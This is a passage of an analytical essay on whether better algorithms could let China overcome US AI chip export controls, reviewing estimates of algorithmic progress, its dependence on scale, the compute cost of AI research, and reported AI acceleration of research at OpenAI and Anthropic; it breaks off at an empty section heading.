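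One answer is that Chinese developers could stop publishing. Ngai and Leung quote Chloe Fang, the founder of an image and video company, as saying that Chinese firms use open models to attract users abroad "and then release better closed-source models later on". A developer that wanted to keep a large breakthrough to itself would have to stop publishing before it released that breakthrough.

A method that both sides use need not help them equally. A smaller cache, for example, eases the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that holds back Chinese chipmakers. Suppose the follower's chips spend three quarters of their time waiting for memory and the leader's spend half. A method that eliminated the wait would make the follower four times as fast and the leader twice as fast, shrinking a tenfold gap to fivefold. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be much weaker in training, where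 processing speed matters more. Still, the assumption that shared progress leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged is a good approximation, but not exact.

### A successor to today's models

All these methods improve one kind of system, the Transformer trained on enormous amounts of text. The more ambitious argument is that something else will replace it.

The argument usually starts with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia B300 can draw 1,400. Because brains and chips are such different hardware, comparing operations is more useful than comparing power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, though he considered values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. One Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so by Carlsmith's central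 figure, matching the first 30 years of a person's brain activity would take about 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

People also learn from much less text than language models do. A child may hear or read around 100 million words by their early teens, while DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. If a learning method as efficient as the brain's could run on chips, Chinese developers would already have more than enough compute to use it.

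Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, is one of the best-known proponents of the view that current methods are far from the best possible. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that AI was returning to an "age of research". He also pointed out that the inventors of the Transformer needed no more than 64 chips, of the kind available in 2017.

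Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, goes further. His 2025 essay "Brain in a box in a basement" argues that a different kind of AI will overtake language models, and that a small group could build it with surprisingly little compute. Byrnes is warning about AI in general, not forecasting what China will do. Hampton makes a milder version of the argument about China, saying its researchers might find a breakthrough that "puts them on a faster track than the US". Hampton thinks this is possible but not likely, because Western developers made most of the recent breakthroughs.

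The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is about to discover how. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 30 years of thinking would take 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as V3's training used.

If a small group with few chips could make the discovery, that group could also be American or from a third country. China's chances would then depend on its share of the researchers with good ideas and on whether anyone funds them. That would still be much better for China than a contest decided by chips.

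### Whether a new paradigm would also reward scale

A method that takes little compute to invent can still work best with a lot of it, as the Transformer did. Sutskever himself expects the new age of research to come "with big computers".

Chips would still be valuable even if an AI were as efficient as the brain. If each copy needed one H100, China could run two million copies on its roughly two million H100 equivalents, and America could run around twenty million once it had the method. America's advantage would then be the number of copies it could run instead of the quality of its models, and it could use the extra copies to look for the next improvement.

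Someone who believes in the new paradigm can reply that the period before America has the method matters most, because two million human-level researchers that no rival can match might achieve a great deal in a year. They can also reply that China may not need to match America.

### Relative and absolute capability

Hampton distinguishes between two aims of export controls. One is to limit China's relative capability by keeping it behind the United States. The other is to limit its absolute capability by keeping it from developing AI that can, for example, help make biological or chemical weapons. Better algorithms threaten the second aim even if China never catches up.

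Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations of training with today's methods, and a country has enough chips for only 10²⁵. If methods become three times as efficient every year, the country reaches that ability in just over two years without buying another chip. Published improvements work just as well as secret ones for this, and the country gets there even if the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

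Hampton used the training threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, 10²⁶ operations, as a rough marker of danger and thought that better algorithms might let China reach the equivalent within a few years. The threshold triggered reporting to the government and was not a measured point at which models become dangerous. Hampton also noted that smaller, specialised models may already pose serious risks, in which case limits on large training runs would do little to prevent those risks.

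Supporters of export controls can answer that delay is useful because the leader reaches a dangerous ability first and can prepare before others have it. How much that helps depends on the threat. An American developer with a model that finds software flaws can use it to repair important systems before a Chinese model finds the same flaws. A head start helps less against a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute even if a better model designs it in a day.

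## How much of AI's progress has come from better algorithms

The assumption that AI methods become about three times as efficient every year comes from studies of past models. Researchers can't observe an algorithm's efficiency directly, so they pick a level of performance and work out how much less compute newer models need to reach it.

Whether a country could catch up through a secret algorithm depends on the average rate of algorithmic progress, whether developers with few chips gain as much from it as those with many, and whether it comes from a few big inventions or hundreds of small improvements.

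### Early measurements in image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made one of the first such measurements in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained well-known image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. By 2019, the most efficient model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency therefore improved about 1.7 times a year, which halved the compute needed every 15 months.

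Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy, a little below AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy it halved every 0.7 months, which would mean a more than 200,000-fold improvement each year. Very few models score that high, so a small difference between two of them can look like very rapid progress. Fitting one statistical model to the results from all levels together is safer.

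### Half the compute every eight months

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the progress in language models came from better algorithms. They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023. Each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was available for one of three standard collections of text.

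They started from a known scaling law, which relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. Loss falls as either N or D grows, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data, and that this bonus grows at a steady rate:

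- effective N = N × e^(a × years)
- effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months.

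The team tried about 90 versions of this model. They tested each version by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In their preferred version, algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and people often round the 2.7 to three.

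From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. A separate calculation attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. This fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute mattered most at the frontier.

Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally. They don't observe a gain that large in their data, and they say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model as good as a huge one.

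The formula also assumes that every developer has the same algorithms in any given year. Some have better ones, and developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the result in either direction. The method overestimates progress if developers with better algorithms use less data because they feel less need for it, and underestimates progress if those developers use more data. In Whitfill's simulations, the method could estimate progress at 93% or 16.5% a year when the true rate was 45%.

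There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated that β, the exponent for data, was about 0.04, but experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate for this would reduce it from 2.7 times a year to an improvement of about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

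### Small gains in small models

Another way to check the figure is to measure individual inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* using ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and leave the rest unchanged. They measured how much compute each version of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer needed to reach the same loss.

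Most of the inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Of these, moving a normalisation step (which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range) saved the most, a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments had almost no effect.

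The gains also overlapped, so their combined effect was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four components changed back to older designs. Based on that product, the modern Transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. The expected gain was 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

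For improvements that are hard to test in such small models, Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other papers: about 2 times for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9, these give about 76 times, far below 22,000.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes similar experiments with small models. Methods that its researchers expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while those they expected to help only at large scale made the smallest models worse.

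### One method at two levels of compute

Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the missing gain. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type. C is the training compute, and the loss is what remains after subtracting 1.9, the part that no model can eliminate because text is never fully predictable:

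- LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. The same invention is therefore worth more to someone with a bigger training run:

| Target loss | Compute for a Transformer | Compute for an LSTM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | about 10¹⁵ | about 8 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 times |
| 2.5 | about 3 × 10¹⁶ | about 9 × 10¹⁷ | 29 times |

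The gain from the Transformer depends on scale. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives an estimated gain of 352 times.

The second scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, so that ten times the compute would mean about five times the parameters but only twice the data. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Correcting the mistake made little difference for small models, but for the largest models of 2023 it had the same effect as about 3.7 times as much compute.

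The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted, including mixture-of-experts, together give a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying this by the gains from the two scale-dependent improvements gives a total of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. A developer who used only 10¹⁶ operations throughout would have gained about 20-fold in total, or 1.3-fold a year.

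The estimate of 3,360 is much less certain than the 7.9. The experiments took three days on eight chips, and the estimate for 2023 extends their curves across about five powers of ten. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. LSTMs might also have scaled better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent tuning Transformers. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain is more certain than the total, because it holds in each of these variations.

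These results also change the meaning of a statement like "algorithms improve threefold every year", because the measured rate depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from existing algorithms gaining a larger advantage as compute grows, without any new invention.

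### What scale dependence means for the side with less compute

On the curves above, a developer with ten times its rival's compute gets a loss about 14% lower than the rival's if both train LSTMs, and about 19% lower if both train Transformers. Its lead is therefore larger when both use the better method.

If only the follower has the method, whether it catches up depends on how much compute it has in absolute terms, as well as on the ratio of its compute to the leader's. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and has secretly invented the Transformer, while the leader still trains LSTMs. With 10¹⁵ operations, the follower's gain of 7.9 times would not quite close the tenfold gap. With 3 × 10¹⁶, its gain of 29 times would put it well ahead.

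China has a lot of compute, though less than America. DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4-Pro, several hundred times the 2023 figure that Gundlach and colleagues use. Algorithmic gains grow from about ten times to thousands of times over a roughly ten-million-fold increase in compute, whereas the gap between the two countries is only about tenfold. On the fitted curves, having a tenth of the compute reduces the gain from the Transformer by a factor of about 2.4. That is a handicap, but a Chinese developer wouldn't lose most of the benefit of a similar invention.

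A method could depend on scale much more strongly than the Transformer does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding by Gundlach and colleagues and sketches an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the paper's model, capability is training compute (T) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A), but A counts only up to the value of T. Suppose A is 100 for both sides. A leader with a T of 100 has a capability of 10,000, while a follower with a T of 10 has a capability of 100, because its algorithms count only up to 10. A tenfold gap in compute becomes a hundredfold gap in capability, and better algorithms don't help the follower until it gets more compute. The paper presents this as a limiting case, not as a description of AI today.

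A country whose supply of chips stopped growing would also see slower progress from algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, estimates the slowdown using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency from 2017 to 2025 would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Even that slower progress would have come almost entirely from the Transformer.

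### Estimates that include data and reasoning

Both main studies cover the period up to 2023 and deal with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Neither covers reasoning models or uses experiments to measure the effect of better training data.

Better data may have contributed more than better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, newer data improved results as much as 12 times the compute would have, and newer recipes as much as 3.7 times. Together they were worth only about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times a year, so these gains overlapped too.

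Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is so low. Their models were too small to benefit from some of the newer methods, and they didn't test synthetic data (text written by AI models). They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. Compute savings measured in a small model don't include this benefit.

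Their result for data might not carry over to large models either. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from almost everything. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. If that is right, careful filtering, unlike the Transformer, gives a bigger boost to the side with less compute. But the boost would shrink as that side approached the frontier, where it most needs help to overtake.

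Reasoning models were a large algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, a reasoning model, on tests of science and mathematics.

It is unclear whether the gain from reasoning depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because training by trial and error only works if the model sometimes gets the answer right, and small models often don't. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the Transformer changes with compute, but nobody has yet done the same for reasoning.

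Other recent estimates use test scores that reflect at least some of these improvements. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they estimated how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes. The average implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But the first generation implies a fivefold fall, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold, and the full range is from 1 to 50 times.

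The highest estimates come from tracking which model reached each level of capability with the least training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates progress at 60 times a year using a weighted average of the trends and 16 times using the median. Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out that newer developers may tune their models to the tests and that test questions leak into training data over time. The author accepted both as important limitations.

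| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and model recipes in small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, at the compute levels of each year to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss in pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on many tests | 6 times (1 to 50) |
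| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a level already reached | 16 to 60 times |

These figures disagree partly because they measure different things. The low figures leave out reasoning, and Patel and Han's is also based on small models. MIRI's figure measures how quickly a developer can match an old result, so it applies to a country that wants to reach today's capabilities in two years, but not to one that wants to overtake the leader.

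Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10 times a year for algorithmic progress across all of training. Ho puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2 and 50, and says his best guess could easily change.

Ho also gives a good reason to doubt that new algorithms alone could make AI 10 times as efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and their designs aren't different enough to explain that. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the gain, though he isn't sure that even these account for a millionfold improvement.

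Training as a whole probably becomes several times more efficient each year. But much of that gain comes from better data, the outputs of stronger models and the growing value of old inventions. The part from new ideas that a developer could keep secret is smaller, and nobody has measured it well.

### A few large steps or many small ones

One secret breakthrough can change a country's position only if a single invention can produce a large gain. The two main studies disagree about how large that gain can be. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain up to 2023 to the Transformer alone. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 7.2 times (range 3.3 to 46), which is about 20% of their total and equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

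Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the second study treats scale. In its formula, the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one. If the Transformer's advantage actually grew with compute, that growth would appear in the formula as steady yearly progress by the whole field. The team also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time. These predicted the data almost as well, so we can't tell from the data which description is right.

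The same explanation fits their finding that algorithmic progress did not slow after 2018. They took this as evidence that the Transformer was not the last big advance. But if the Transformer's value rises with compute, measured progress would have continued even with few new ideas, because training runs were growing quickly.

The experiments suggest that model design improves in large steps. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the four later changes to the Transformer together multiplied efficiency by 1.33. Reasoning then multiplied it by about ten within a short period. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024, a few months before o1. This is weak evidence of a step, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

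Data seems to have improved more gradually, as successive teams collected more text and filtered it better. Developers also find small improvements all the time. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every frontier company regularly discovers gains of around 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and once in a while 10 times. Amodei can see unpublished methods that outsiders can't, but he gives no figures for how often the large gains occur.

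A developer could in theory build a large advantage from many small secret improvements. Thirteen gains of 1.2 times each would produce a tenfold advantage if they multiplied perfectly, but in practice the developer would need more because such gains overlap. It would also have to keep all of them secret from a rival that is finding its own. Such improvements might explain some of the differences that Mertens and colleagues found between developers, but accumulating them is more like running a better laboratory than making a breakthrough.

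Since 2017, two publicly known inventions, the Transformer and reasoning, have each raised efficiency about tenfold or more at the scale where developers used them. A secret invention would appear in these studies only as an unexplained efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues' total falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which they suggest may be due to better data, errors in their curves and many smaller inventions. Secret methods could also explain some of that gap, but it is too small to contain a hidden invention on the scale of the Transformer.

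## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes large amounts of compute

If finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, a country with fewer chips will tend to fall behind in algorithms too, because its researchers can only use the chips it has.

### Why research uses compute

An idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may make its training unstable. Other ideas look useless in small models because they help only large ones. Researchers can rarely tell from theory how an idea will behave at scale, so they have to repeat their tests on larger and larger models.

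The last tests are the expensive ones. Developers usually increase parameters and training tokens together, so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a hundredth of the compute. Suppose a developer tests 100 ideas at a hundredth of the final model's size, 20 at a tenth and 3 at a third. The numbers are invented, but the costs follow from them:

| Size of test model | Ideas tested | Total compute, relative to the final training run |
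|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1/10 | 20 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 33% |

A country with a tenth of the leader's chips would easily have enough compute for the first row. It would have trouble with the last row, so it would know less about which of its ideas work at full scale.

### How developers divide their spending

Companies rarely reveal what they spend on experiments, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the two companies' released models and compared it with the disclosed totals. Denain and Wu had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

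| Developer and period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, but also generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. The shares measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for one another.

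A follower that learns from the leader which ideas work should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs fits this, but about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model whose compute is very uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. This suggests that followers still have to do a lot of their own testing, though three companies are limited evidence.

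### What 36 innovations cost

These budgets show what companies spend, which may be much more than a discovery needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at individual discoveries instead. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those the two models inherited from their predecessors. Listing only methods that developers used leaves out papers that attracted attention but had no practical effect.

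For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also recorded the total speed of the chips.

| Innovation | Origin | Operations in the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to encode word order | Chinese company, 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
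| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | American academics, 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | DeepMind, 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The Transformer, probably the most valuable invention on the list, was one of those that took the least compute to develop. Its inventors trained their models on a machine with eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Rotary position embedding is even more relevant to a country with few chips, because a Chinese company developed it with very little compute and both Meta and DeepSeek adopted it.

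Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways to do exactly the same calculation, so researchers don't have to train a model to check whether they make it worse. Some still need many chips for a short time because they coordinate work across a large cluster. The most demanding used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

Barnett also estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations using no more total operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half could also have been developed with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

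The discoveries that took little compute are mostly older. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5 times a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were also spending more on each innovation. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² operations, and a compute cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled them out.

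But China is nowhere near such a cap. The experiments for latent attention took about 5% of the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, they would have cost around $250,000 and used its 2,048 chips for less than three days. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. China has the equivalent of roughly 2,000 times that many H100s. The world's stock of AI compute has also been growing by about 3.3 times a year, faster than the compute needed for an innovation, although China's own stock may grow more slowly if Washington enforces its controls.

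This is the best evidence that useful research doesn't need a frontier budget. It has several gaps, most of which Barnett points out, and they don't all bias the conclusion in the same direction.

The totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, mainly because papers usually leave out failed experiments. The totals also exclude later work by others to check that a method still holds up in much larger models. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer mainly on translation, and it took years of further work using far more compute to show how well it scaled.

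On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to limit their use of compute. A team with fewer chips could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner, so the work may have required less compute than they used. Barnett also thinks scarcity could steer researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop.

The list leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, which may have taken far more compute to find. It also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out innovations in reasoning. Finally, it counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much it improves efficiency. A country that needs a tenfold gain might be able to develop half of the innovations and still miss the one that would provide it.

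### How many attempts each side can afford

The budgets and the catalogue are compatible if most of the budget goes on things other than the published experiments behind successful ideas. At DeepSeek's assumed prices, OpenAI's $4.5 billion would pay for about 18,000 research projects the size of latent attention, and Zhipu's $189 million for about 750. Both figures are too high, because much of the money went on other work, but they suggest that a Chinese developer can afford to try hundreds of ideas at this scale and a leading American one many thousands.

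If every attempt had the same small chance of producing a breakthrough, OpenAI would expect to find about 24 for each one Zhipu found. That almost certainly overstates OpenAI's advantage, because no company has 18,000 equally good ideas to test, and companies tend to test their best ideas first. How much the extra compute helps depends on whether progress is limited by the number of experiments or by the number of people with good ideas.

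### Whether researchers can replace compute

Economists treat this as a question about how easily labour can replace compute in research, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the company doesn't change the ratio, the elasticity is zero, and the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

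A standard formula connects the elasticity σ to research output, where K is compute and L is labour:

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of K × L. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity. Set K and L to 1 for the leader, and give the follower equally many researchers but a tenth of the compute:

| Elasticity | Follower's research output, relative to the leader's | Researchers it needs to match the leader |
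|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 18% | no number is enough (the limit is 20%) |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 2.6 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |

If the elasticity is below about 0.77, the follower can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by hiring more researchers. If the elasticity is 2.6, it could do so with 2.5 times as many researchers, which is within the range some forecasters expect for China.

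Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for the years from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They then fitted this equation:

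ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and developers used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two was 2.58, so they look like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model starts from the idea that researchers need experiments near the scale of the best current models. Larger models then make every experiment more expensive. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that it could pay for:

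number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x measures how far researchers can generalise from small tests. If experiments a thousandth of the size of the final run are good enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

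The two answers come from the same data. Compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if experiments were essential.

Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the point where the two inputs stop being good substitutes. The second stayed near or below zero in every check, but it depends on the very rough assumption that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu assumed this because they had no yearly figures for research compute. The assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has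 changed much. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that spending outside the final training runs was about nine times the spending on them, though the categories in the two studies may differ. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

The second model suggests that a follower should try to learn more from smaller experiments. With a tenth of the leader's research compute, it can run as many useful experiments on models of the same size if its x is ten times as high, meaning that it learns as much from tests that use a tenth of the compute. This may be possible, since even in 2024 the published experiments in Barnett's catalogue used far less compute than a frontier training run. But small tests are least informative about scale-dependent improvements, whose benefits appear mainly in large models.

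### How much research AI already does

Both models assume that people do the labour, but at the leading American companies AI agents increasingly write code, run experiments and look for faults with limited supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* showed this spending doubling about once a month.

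Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of compute had also grown greatly. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says compute also limits progress and may matter more as agents remove other obstacles.

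More agent work doesn't necessarily speed up progress. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data for evidence of faster progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

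Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking had shown no recent speed-up as of August. An acceleration at one company could easily be hard to see in public models, but the effect on AI progress as a whole is less certain than METR's headline figure.

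*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration so far. Chips may still matter as much to research as they did before agents, because training compute is different from experiment compute and Anthropic has had plenty of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending grows about fourfold a year. A company in that position may never meet a bottleneck that would stop a country with a fixed stock of chips.

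Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high for a related reason. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With experiment compute fixed, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. Doubling both labour and experiment compute would also double that rate. When Tadepalli accounts for growth in experiment compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. The exponents in the equation are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

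### What automated research does for the side with fewer chips

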